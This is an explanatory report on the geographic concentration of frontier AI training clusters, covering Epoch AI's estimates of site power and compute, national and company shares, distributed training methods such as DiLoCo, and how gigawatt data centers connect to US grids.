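# The Geographic Concentration of Frontier AI Training Clusters: Power Supply, Competition with China and Cooperation Among Allies

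## Where the largest AI training clusters are and how they are counted

Frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, are trained in a small number of very large data centers, most of them in the United States. In late 2026, each of the largest sites can draw about as much power as a mid-sized city, holds hundreds of thousands of specialised chips or more, and costs tens of billions of dollars. Electricity has become one of the main limits on where companies can build them. Governments that have or want such sites now treat chips, power plants and grid connections as matters of national strategy.

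Most public numbers on AI clusters come from one research group, Epoch AI, which keeps open databases of AI data centers, chip shipments between countries, and the companies that own and use the chips. Its numbers are estimates and change from month to month. The databases also count different things, so a country's share of the world's AI capacity depends on which one is used.

### Chips, clusters and sites

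Training an AI model means running an enormous quantity of text, images or other data through it and adjusting its billions of internal numbers to improve its outputs. Inference is running the trained model to produce answers or actions. Developers also use a great deal of computing power for research, in which they test ideas in trial runs before starting a large training run.

The same kinds of chips can do all of this work. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known. Google (TPU), Amazon (Trainium) and the Chinese company Huawei (Ascend) design their own chips. People in the field use the word "compute" for the amount of work such chips can do.

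Technicians mount the chips in servers and the servers in racks. One standard Nvidia rack, a little over two metres tall, holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A rack in an ordinary data center draws about 10 kilowatts. A training cluster is a large group of chips networked to work together on one model. It may fill one hall, one building, or several buildings on a campus.

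Epoch AI's site list counts AI data centers rather than training clusters. Epoch AI defines an AI data center as one or more buildings near each other (usually less than 10 km apart) that have a common hardware owner or operator and run specialised AI hardware. The buildings need not share a network, so a site near the top of the list has room for a very large training cluster but may not contain one.

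### Megawatts, PUE and H100-equivalents

Analysts usually give the size of a site as electrical power, in megawatts (MW, a million watts) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that a site drawing 1 GW uses about as much electricity as a million US homes.

IT power is the electrical capacity that the computing hardware needs, excluding cooling. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the facility's total power divided by its IT power. Engineers normally calculate it from the energy a site uses over a period. Epoch AI's *Methodology* instead uses the ratio of the two peak capacities, which is slightly higher because cooling equipment uses the most power on hot days. Unless it has better evidence for a site, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (companies that own very large data centers, such as Amazon, Google,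 Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) and 1.4 for everyone else.

Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which the AI developer Anthropic uses, has an IT power of 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*.

- With a peak PUE of 1.2, the whole facility needs about 1,244 MW.
- Running flat out for all 8,760 hours of a year, it would use about 10.9 million megawatt-hours, or 10.9 terawatt-hours (TWh).
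- Large AI sites typically average 60–80% of their capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. That brings the yearly figure down to between 6.5 and 8.7 TWh.

The average draw is then between about 750 and 1,000 MW, compared with about 800 MW for San Diego. New Carlisle cools its halls with outside air, so its true PUE may be lower than 1.2.

Megawatts measure a site's power. To measure its computing capacity, Epoch AI uses the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI divides the maximum number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

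Eight-bit compute is a sensible measure of training capacity because, as far as Epoch AI knows, most frontier training runs use 8-bit arithmetic. It is less suitable for measuring inference capacity, which also depends on memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

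### The largest sites in late 2026

On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* listed New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 MW of IT power. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, followed with about 946 MW and Stargate Abilene in Texas with about 824 MW. Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceXAI, the AI business SpaceX formed when it took over Elon Musk's xAI. Oracle owns the chips at Abilene and OpenAI uses them.

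Epoch AI has since raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW, so the site now ranks first in power as well as computing capacity.

| Site | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | Compute (H100e) | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
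| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

The last column shows why Colossus 2 already led in compute in early November, when it had less power than New Carlisle. New Carlisle runs on Amazon's Trainium2 chips. In October 2025 the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 of them were in use there, and Epoch AI matched that number to seven buildings with 398 MW of IT power and 300,000 H100e, or about 0.8 kilowatts and 0.6 H100e per chip. Colossus 2 uses newer Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the first batch of about 110,000 at 239 MW and 278,000 H100e, or about 2.2 kilowatts and 2.5 H100e per chip. Each Nvidia chip therefore provides about four times the compute of a Trainium2 chip for slightly less than three times the electricity.

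Chips can make a much bigger difference than this. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia gets only 81,000 H100e from 170 MW, or fewer than 500 per megawatt. A ranking by power alone therefore places sites with older or weaker chips too high.

The site with the most compute changes often. Google's site at Papillion, Nebraska, held the record in August 2024 with 80,000 H100e, but Colossus 1 in Memphis overtook it within weeks. From June 2025 the record moved between New Carlisle, Fairwater Atlanta and Prometheus until Colossus 2 passed them all in mid-2026. Epoch AI found that the record for compute doubled every seven months over the whole period. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for IT power doubled every ten months; compute grew faster because newer chips perform more computation per watt.

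The largest sites under construction, all in the United States, should be about twice the size of today's largest. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin will reach 2,263 MW of IT power, New Carlisle 1,925 MW, OpenAI's Stargate New Mexico 1,750 MW and Meta's Hyperion, in Louisiana, 1,632 MW. It expects Colossus 2 to finish at 1,531 MW in 2027.

These dates are extrapolations. Fairwater Wisconsin had one working building and 369 MW in July 2026. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* assumes an average construction time of two years for nine more buildings, counted from May 2026, when the ground was still being graded. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* projected that the site would draw 3.3 GW in total by late 2027. The current projection implies that the site will reach about 2.7 GW, at a PUE of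 1.2, some months later than that.

Forecasts for sites closer to completion have been more accurate. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to have 1.4 million H100e in 2026, close to the present estimate. It also expected total facility power to pass 1 GW at New Carlisle in January 2026 and at Colossus 2 in February. Epoch AI's later timelines show New Carlisle passing 1 GW in about March and Colossus 2 in about June.

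### How Epoch AI estimates a site's capacity

Companies seldom publish the capacity of a site, so Epoch AI infers it from outside evidence. It finds candidate sites in announcements, news reports, social media and older databases, then buys satellite images of them. Unlike a warehouse, an AI data center has rows of fans or chillers outside or on the roof, a line of backup generators along its side, and an electrical substation close by. Images taken over time show when the land was cleared and the roofs were completed. In the United States, diesel generators and gas turbines need air-quality permits, and these local permit applications often list the number of generators, the planned buildings and the owner.

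The cooling equipment gives a first estimate of power, because nearly all the electricity that chips consume turns into heat. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of one cooling unit from its type, size and fans, using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It then multiplies by the number of units and divides by an allowance for heat from other equipment. At one Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling. The water flow in the building's permit converts to almost exactly the same number.

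A chip count, where one exists, gives a more reliable result:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The factor of 1.14 covers computing hardware outside the AI servers. For instance, SpaceX's stock market filing gives about 210 MW of "compute power" for the first batch of chips at Colossus 2. Epoch AI takes this to be the power of the servers and multiplies it by 1.14 to get the 239 MW in its timeline. Where the chips are unknown, Epoch AI works backwards from IT power and guesses the chip type from what the owner was buying about three months earlier.

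When Epoch AI first applied its cooling model to Fairwater Wisconsin, it estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The model does not cover Amazon's standard building, which has no visible fans, so the figures for New Carlisle are based on chip counts, permits and construction progress.

Epoch AI believes its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. That gives a range of about 740 to 1,450 MW for New Carlisle and, on the newer estimate, about 890 to 1,740 MW for Colossus 2. The ranges overlap so much that either site could be the larger. It is much safer to say that both are several times larger than anything that existed in 2024.

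The database began in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the world's AI compute. By September 2026 it had 86 sites and an estimated 44%, and on 3 December Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Much of the rest is probably in data centers below 100 MW, which are harder to find.

The gaps are worst outside the United States, where permits are often unavailable. Epoch AI partly compensates by including smaller foreign sites, but only three of the 86 sites in September were Chinese. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualisation of the same data, attributes this to the limits of open sources and warns against treating it as evidence of where companies are building. In a slightly earlier edition of Epoch AI's list, the largest foreign site was DayOne Nusajaya in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, which ranked fifth by power at 473 MW.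 Texas has 15 of the 99 sites now on the list, and Ohio and Virginia have seven each.

### Shares by country

Because of those gaps, adding up the site list is a poor way to estimate national shares. Epoch AI's database of chip imports is better suited to this. It starts from customs records and adds the chips that countries make for themselves, so it can count hardware in buildings that no satellite analyst has identified. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that, by this method, 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. All other countries together received the remaining 18% or so.

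The American share of new compute has been rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's yearly figures, reports that the United States received 60–63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. It also reports that China received 18% of the chips, nearly twice its share of the computing power, because its chips are weaker on average.

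*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by researchers at Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the older and widely quoted figures of about 75% for the United States and about 15% for China. Its list of individual AI supercomputers, assembled from public reports, covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity. Federal Reserve staff later used Epoch AI's cluster data up to July 2025, and the capacities in *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data* work out at 69% for the United States, 18% for China and 4% for the European Union. The Federal Reserve calls its Chinese total a lower bound.

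The fall from 15% to 10% is poor evidence that China has lost ground, because the two figures come from different counting methods. The yearly import figures are better evidence because they use the same method throughout.

Customs records are also imperfect, because tariff categories mix AI servers with other computers and two countries can classify the same shipment differently. In the Federal Reserve data for July 2025, the value of Taiwan's shipments to the United States in the main server category was more than twice as high in American import records as in Taiwan's export records. Across all three AI-related categories, however, the two countries' totals agreed to within about 3%. The totals are therefore more reliable than the split between products.

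Smuggling is a larger problem for the Chinese figure. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country.

A cluster's users may also be in a different country from its chips. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, and any database of imports would count that capacity towards Malaysia. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented foreign capacity made up about a fifth of China's compute supply in November 2026.

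### Owners and users

Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI bases this estimate on chip makers' sales figures, which it divides among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' reports and news stories. The estimate excludes smuggled chips. The 71% is close to the 72% located in the United States, but the two figures cover different sets of chips because the five companies also build abroad.

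When a developer rents chips from a cloud company, Epoch AI attributes them to the cloud company. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they depend on. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* reports that the data center company QTS built the site's buildings, Microsoft is the tenant and owns the chips, and OpenAI probably trains models on them. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, but a competitor, Anthropic, has used the entire site since May 2026 under an agreement noted in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*.

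A separate database tries to establish who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | Compute in use (H100e) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
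| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because Google and Meta also use chips for advertising, search and other products, Google uses some for cloud customers, and neither company discloses how it divides them. OpenAI is easier to track because it has published its total power, which roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025, rising from about 0.2 GW to 0.6 GW and then to 1.9 GW.

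No leading developer gets all its compute from a single site. New Carlisle, which Anthropic used, was the world's largest data center by compute at the end of 2025. Its capacity of about 471,000 H100e was about 40% of Anthropic's estimated total.

### Training, research and inference

Developers use only part of their compute to train the models they release. Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for inference and the other half for research and training. In 2024, research and training took a larger share, and most of that went to experiments rather than final training runs. Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other developers. If OpenAI also used most of its research and training compute for experiments in 2025, final training runs took less than a quarter of its total compute that year.

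This division is mostly secret for any particular building. Operators can partition a site among several customers or run many jobs on it at once. Colossus 2, for example, serves SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. Operators can also move chips from training to inference when a training run ends. Epoch AI says only that Microsoft's two Fairwater sites likely provide training compute for OpenAI. A site's H100e figure is therefore best read as an upper limit on the size of the training run it could host by itself.

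## Why training gathers at a few sites and how far it can be spread

Chips that train one model must keep exchanging results, and the whole run pauses while they do. This is the main technical reason developers put the chips close together. In theory, though, sites a thousand kilometres apart can train one model with little loss of speed if enough optical fibre connects them. Much of the concentration comes from money, chip supply and the convenience of running one campus instead of several.

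### One step of synchronous training

The internal numbers that training adjusts are called parameters. In synchronous training, the standard method, a developer loads copies of the model onto many groups of chips and repeats the same step hundreds of thousands of times:

1. Each group runs its own share of a batch of data through its copy of the model and measures the errors.
2. From the errors it computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each parameter that would reduce them.
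3. The groups exchange their gradients and average them.
4. Every group applies the same average to its copy, so all the copies match again.

No group of GPUs can start the next step until the exchange is complete, so one slow part leaves all the other GPUs idle, as Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, explains in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. Each step takes as long as the slowest group's computing plus any part of the exchange that cannot run in the background.

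*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) measured how much time this waiting wastes. The Google team trained a small model on eight groups of chips from two hardware generations. The slowest group was 18% behind the fastest, and the team added a further 10% of artificial variation. When every group had to wait for all the others, the system spent only 84% of its time on useful work.

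Breakdowns cause the same problem, and they become more frequent as clusters grow. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 150,000 chips has a failure every three and a half minutes, and one of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. In the team's simulations, plain synchronous training did useful work 72% of the time at the smaller size and 27% at the larger. A system that drops the failed chips and continues with the rest did useful work 88% and 58% of the time. The assumed failure rate is deliberately harsh, so these results are a better guide to the trend than to the performance of a real cluster.

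Data center designers respond by making the network short and fast. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) calls the speed of light a key bottleneck and explains how the company's Fairwater sites deal with it. The 72 GPUs in a rack exchange data at 1.8 terabytes per second, about 18 times the speed of the links between racks. Liquid cooling lets Microsoft run about 140 kilowatts through each rack. The halls have two storeys so that cables can run up and down as well as across. Shorter cables also cost less and fail less often.

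### Chips and megawatts for one run

The number of chips a run needs follows from four quantities:

Chips needed = total operations / (speed per chip × utilisation × time)

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a forecast that the US Electric Power Research Institute prepared with Epoch AI, gives 30–40% as typical for training. Take a run of 10^27 operations that must finish in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), on chips that do 10^15 operations per second at 40% utilisation:

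10^27 / (10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000) ≈ 290,000 chips

At 30% utilisation, the number of chips needed rises to about 386,000. The assumed speed is roughly that of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. The same chip's rated speed doubles in 8-bit arithmetic, so 146,000 chips would be enough if utilisation did not fall.

EPRI allows about 1,500 watts of data center capacity for each H100. The chip uses 700 watts, the rest of the server roughly doubles that, and cooling and other building equipment add 10–30%. At that rate, 290,000 H100s need about 435 MW. Newer chips need less power for the same computing capacity. Fairwater Atlanta gets about 1,210 H100 equivalents from each megawatt of IT power, so it would need 240 MW to match those 290,000 H100s, or about 290 MW with cooling.

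A run of this size would be larger than any publicly known in 2025. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, published that October, put the largest run to date, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. The larger run would occupy less than 40% of Fairwater Atlanta in late 2026. Colossus 2 could complete about 10^28 operations in 100 days if it did nothing else and used 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation.

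### What has to travel between the chips

A large model does not fit on one chip, so developers divide the work in several ways at once. Data parallelism gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and part of the batch, as in the steps above. Pipeline parallelism gives each group some of the model's layers, and each group passes its results to the next. Tensor parallelism splits the calculation inside every layer, so the chips must combine partial results several times per layer before they can go on.

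The difference in traffic is very large. Suppose a developer wants to split the run of 10^27 operations between two sites. The model has a trillion parameters in 128 layers, all of which process every token (a word or piece of a word).

- Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the run covers about 167 trillion tokens.
- Bigger batches would mean fewer exchanges, but beyond a certain size extra data in a batch adds little. Epoch AI extrapolates from published research that this limit is about 1.1 billion tokens for a dataset of 2,000 trillion, and that it grows with the square root of the dataset.
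- For 167 trillion tokens, the limit is about 320 million tokens per batch. The run then needs about 520,000 updates, one every 16 or 17 seconds.

With 16-bit numbers, each site would have to send the following amounts for every update:

| Method | What the two sites divide | When they exchange data | Sent each way per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The batch | Once per update | 2 terabytes |
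| Pipeline parallelism | The layers | Where the layers change site | 16 terabytes |
| Tensor parallelism | The work inside each layer | Four times per layer | 8,400 terabytes |

Developers therefore keep tensor parallelism inside a rack or a few neighbouring racks, and use data parallelism over the longest distances. Its 2 terabytes are simply one 16-bit number for each of the trillion parameters, and the amount stays the same however large the batch is. How long the transfer takes depends on the link:

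| Link | Capacity | Time for one exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Home internet upload | 60 megabits per second | 3 days |
| Business internet connection | 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes |
| One GPU's network port at a Fairwater site | 800 gigabits per second | 20 seconds |
| One pair of optical fibres with 64 channels | 51 terabits per second | 0.3 seconds |
| MAREA transatlantic cable | 200 terabits per second | 0.08 seconds |

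Inside a site, many ports send parts of the gradient at the same time. If each of the 72 GPUs in a single rack sent its part, the transfer would take about 0.3 seconds.

If the developer accepts a 5% slowdown, the exchange can take about 0.8 seconds of each 16-second step, which requires roughly 20 terabits per second. One modern fibre pair has more than twice that capacity. Distance adds little delay, because light in fibre covers 1,000 km in five milliseconds and data parallelism incurs that delay only once or twice per update. A private cable between two campuses is therefore sufficient for this method, although the ordinary internet is far too slow.

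### Why so few companies build at this scale

Price alone excludes nearly everyone from building such a site. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of Fairwater Atlanta at $24.1 billion, or about $38 million per megawatt of IT power. The example run's share of that cost is about $9 billion. Epoch AI projects that Fairwater Wisconsin will cost $85.7 billion by 2028.

A developer with enough money also has to obtain chips, whose supply is limited by the capacity for making advanced memory and packaging. The five big hyperscalers already hold 71% of the world's AI compute. A newcomer that wanted 290,000 H100e for one training run would need nearly half as much compute as SpaceXAI was using in total in December 2025, and more to run experiments and serve customers.

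A developer with far fewer chips cannot make up the difference by training for longer. With a tenth of the chips, the example run would take 1,000 days, and by then better chips and algorithms would have made the model obsolete. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the useful limit at around 14 months, because a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later with better equipment. Training GPT-4 took about 95 days. Extending a run of that length to 14 months would cut the required cluster size by a factor of 4.4, and perfect utilisation, which nobody will reach, would cut it by a further factor of 2.5. The combined factor of 11 would offset only 18 months of growth in the compute used to train the largest models, which was increasing about fivefold a year. Competition keeps actual runs far shorter than 14 months, and EPRI found that many recent frontier runs lasted close to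 100 days.

These pressures explain why few companies train frontier models, but each company could still spread its chips over many towns. Epoch AI gives several reasons why they prefer not to. Every long-distance link is another thing that can fail, and using several sites makes it harder to save progress, schedule jobs and restart after a fault. Each site also needs its own permits, builders and electricians. A single campus is also safer if training methods change, because it can run any method designed for dispersed sites as well as new ones that need too much communication for dispersed sites to run.

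### How fast sites and runs are growing

The record for compute at a single site has grown 3.3 times a year, doubling every seven months, and the record for power has grown 2.3 times a year, doubling every ten months. Both trends rest on few observations. When Epoch AI varied its compute data at random within plausible errors, the compute growth rate ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year. Epoch AI gives the power trend a 90% confidence interval of 1.9 to 2.7 times a year, but this is based on only six records, and in two of them New Carlisle broke its own record. The record sites projected for 2028 have about half the power that the trend predicts, and a line fitted through the projected records rises by only 1.5 times a year. Epoch AI regards this as weak evidence of a slowdown, which seems right, since companies may yet announce or enlarge other sites.

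The power of a single training run is a separate quantity. EPRI forecasts it with a simple relation:

Power growth = compute growth / (growth in run length × growth in hardware efficiency)

Training compute had grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. EPRI assumed that this growth would continue, that runs would lengthen by 10–20% a year, and that hardware would become 33–52% more efficient each year. On these assumptions, the power needed for the largest run would grow 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year, from around 100 MW in early 2025 to 1–2 GW by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030.

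On that path, the largest run in late 2026 would draw roughly 400 to 700 MW. New Carlisle and Colossus 2 can each already supply more than 1.2 GW, so the 2028 forecast looks reasonable and possibly low, although a single run may use only part of a site.

The 2030 forecast is harder to meet on one campus. Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest site under construction, should reach about 2.7 GW, including cooling, in 2028. If the record then grew 1.5 times a year, it would be about 6 GW in mid-2030. Only a return to the faster trend would bring it to 14 GW, near the top of EPRI's range. A developer that wants a training run of that size but cannot get enough power in one place will have to combine sites.

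### Several sites on dedicated fibre

Microsoft has built the most ambitious network for spreading training across sites. Its Fairwater campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta are about 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire, and a private optical network connects them to each other and to older AI sites. Microsoft has deployed 120,000 miles of new and repurposed fibre for it. The company says it built the second campus so far from the first because land and electricity were available there. Other developers also have reason to spread out, because a single very large grid connection is hard to get.

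At Epoch AI's figure of $53,000 per kilometre for burying cable, a new route of that length would cost about $60 million, a quarter of one percent of the cost of the Atlanta site. Microsoft says the network lets distant sites work together on "nearly real-time" training, but neither of its two announcements reports how much a training run slows down when it is split between sites.

Google has more experience with training across sites, but over shorter distances. EPRI notes that Google trained Gemini models across data centers in separate metropolitan areas and has reportedly built clusters spread over 15 to 50 miles. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis, which counts linked campuses as one supercomputer, ranked Google's groups around Omaha and Columbus as the two largest in the world. Epoch AI lists each campus separately, so no single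 Google site appears near the top of its ranking. In its June 2026 data, Google's four sites at Omaha, Papillion, Council Bluffs and Lincoln had about 510,000 H100e in total, as much as Stargate Abilene. This total does not show whether Google uses all four sites for a single training run.

Epoch AI wrote in the same month that clusters spanning several campuses were uncommon and that companies had demonstrated them only below frontier scale. Gemini Ultra is a partial exception. It used 55,000 Google chips in multiple data centers, and IFP called it the most compute-intensive model known at the time. In 2025, Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart.

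The best evidence for larger distances is a design study by Epoch AI, which examined whether 23 sites in the eastern United States, each beside a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, could together carry out a 10 GW training run. The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters and would need an update about every five seconds. A 4,800 km ring of fibre would connect the sites.

- Delay: a signal takes 24 milliseconds to go round the ring. Switching at each site adds almost nothing.
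- Bandwidth: to finish an exchange in about 220 milliseconds, each link must carry 6 petabits per second, which is 30 times the capacity of the MAREA cable and requires about 120 fibre pairs.
- Cost: the fibre comes to $290 million and the switches to $120 million, against about $90 billion for the data centers and $150 billion for the server racks.
- Lost time: at most 5%, or five days in a run of 100.

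The physics and prices in this study are solid, and they show that a 10 GW run does not need a 10 GW campus. However, the study assumes that engineers have solved the problem of coordinating millions of chips and that the power plants could spare the electricity. Epoch AI itself expects companies to secure the largest single sites they can and to spread a run only when they have no other option. Even the smallest of the study's dispersed sites would hold about 110,000 GPUs and have more than three times the compute of Huawei's site at Horinger.

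A long-distance test network in China reportedly trains models at nearly the efficiency of a single site. This would be important if true, but comparing it with these results requires a primary source that gives the model size, the number of chips and the link capacity.

### Synchronising less often

A developer can also change the training method so that sites need to communicate much less. The best-known approach is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023 and has revised several times. Each of M sites starts from the same parameters and trains alone for H steps on its own data. It then compares its new parameters with the ones it started from. The sites average these differences:

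Δ = (1/M) × Σ (starting parameters − parameters at site m)

A second optimisation procedure treats Δ as a gradient and updates the shared model, and every site then continues training from the updated version. Total traffic falls by a factor of H. A later version of the method divides the model into fragments and sends them at different times, so the link carries a small, steady flow of data instead of a burst every H steps.

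Both earlier versions made every site wait for the slowest. The 2026 version, Decoupled DiLoCo, removes the wait. A central program collects fragments from whichever sites are ready, gives more weight to sites that have processed more data, and sends back the merged result while the sites continue training. In the experiment with mixed hardware, useful time rose from 84% to 100% when the program merged as soon as one group was ready, but the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. A short grace period for late groups kept useful time at 100% and brought the score back to 37.0.

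The method has performed about as well as ordinary training in the tests published so far. For a model with 5 billion parameters, Douillard and colleagues report average text scores of 69.8 with eight separate groups and 70.1 with conventional training; the image scores were 58.8 and 58.7. In the simulation with 1.2 million failure-prone chips, Decoupled DiLoCo did useful work 88% of the time. In *Decoupled DiLoCo*, a blog post about the project, Douillard (2026) compares that with 27% for conventional training. The fairer comparison is with a conventional system that can continue without its failed chips, which did useful work 58% of the time.

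The savings in bandwidth are much larger. Douillard puts the requirement across eight data centers at 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for conventional training. The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions on links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation would have allowed.

In the trillion-parameter example, with the team's setting of H = 24, the method would need about 40 gigabits per second instead of 20 terabits. Sending each parameter less often cuts the required bandwidth by a factor of 24, and letting the transfer take the whole step instead of a twentieth of it cuts it by another factor of 20. A company could rent a connection like that almost anywhere with good infrastructure.

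The main weakness of this evidence is its scale. Training a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10^22 operations, and the example run would take about 33,000 times as many. The project used thousands of real chips and simulated the use of millions. Douillard and colleagues found that the method compares better with conventional training as models grow, and matched conventional results at 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. These results are encouraging, but a developer with $9 billion of chips at stake would want to see them repeated in models a hundred times larger.

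Decoupled DiLoCo may first prove useful for borrowing spare capacity. In one experiment, extra chips at other locations became available for part of a run. Doubling the number of groups during those periods shortened training by 25% with Decoupled DiLoCo, while conventional training became 2% slower. The conventional method lost time reorganising, and its exchanges took longer.

### Reinforcement learning and other dispersed work

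Much of the work of making a frontier model is now reinforcement learning, which differs from the run described above. The model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, which can take place at many sites at once because one attempt does not depend on another.

Only the chips that compute the updates need the dense network, because remote sites exchange little data with them. A remote site occasionally needs a fresh copy of the model, and a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits takes 27 minutes to arrive over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. The site can keep working with the old copy in the meantime, though its attempts will be slightly out of date. It sends back mostly text. A billion tokens of attempts amount to about 4 gigabytes, which the same connection carries in a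 few seconds.

Epoch AI expects that much of the compute in a 10 GW cluster would in practice go to such attempts and to generating synthetic training data. It treats its own design, a single run on existing data, as the worst case for spreading training across sites. Separate experiments are even easier to spread out because they need no connection to each other. Since most research compute goes to experiments, a developer could put a large part of its chips wherever it finds electricity and still keep one dense site for its largest run.

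The most dispersed form of training uses volunteers' computers over the public internet. Epoch AI found that such projects were growing about 20-fold a year and could in principle work at frontier scale, but were unlikely to assemble a frontier amount of compute this decade. If the industry itself spread training across more sites, the same few companies would still own the chips and each data center would still be too big to hide, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* points out.

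## How a gigawatt site connects to the grid

Even when a training run is spread over several campuses, each campus needs hundreds of megawatts. The grid has to carry that power on the hottest afternoon and the coldest morning of the year without overloading a line or transformer. A data center this size is a large load, meaning a single customer big enough that engineers must study its effect on the grid before connecting it. Interconnection includes the study, the approval and the work of building the connection, and in the busiest parts of the United States it can take longer than constructing the data center.

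Most of the demand falls on two US grids. PJM Interconnection operates the country's largest grid, which stretches from New Jersey to Chicago and includes Northern Virginia. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates the grid that supplies about 90% of the state's electricity. Utilities in these two regions account for 72% of the 183 GW of large loads with signed construction or supply agreements, according to Wood Mackenzie data in pv magazine USA's *U.S. data center pipeline growth slows as grid constraints mount* (2026).

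### From application to energised substation

Rules differ between grids, but a request for a 1,000 MW site goes through roughly these steps:

1. **Application.** The developer tells the utility where the site is, how much power it will draw at its peak and how quickly that demand will grow.
2. **Load study.** Engineers add the site to a computer model of the grid and simulate the hours of highest demand, usually with an important line or power plant out of service. They look for overloaded equipment, low voltage and instability.
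3. **Upgrades.** The engineers list what the grid would need to pass the test. This might be a new substation, heavier wires nearby or a long transmission line.
4. **Cost allocation.** The utility estimates the price and divides it between the developer and other customers.
5. **Agreement.** The two sides sign a contract that fixes the site's maximum demand, the dates, the payments and the financial security.
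6. **Construction.** The utility obtains permits and equipment, builds the upgrades, tests them and energises the substation, often in stages.

In PJM, the local utility handles most of the connection process. In its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power, describes how the utility studies the request under its own procedures and adds the upgrades to its local plan. PJM then checks that those upgrades do not harm the wider network. PJM's own rules contain no specific study for large loads.

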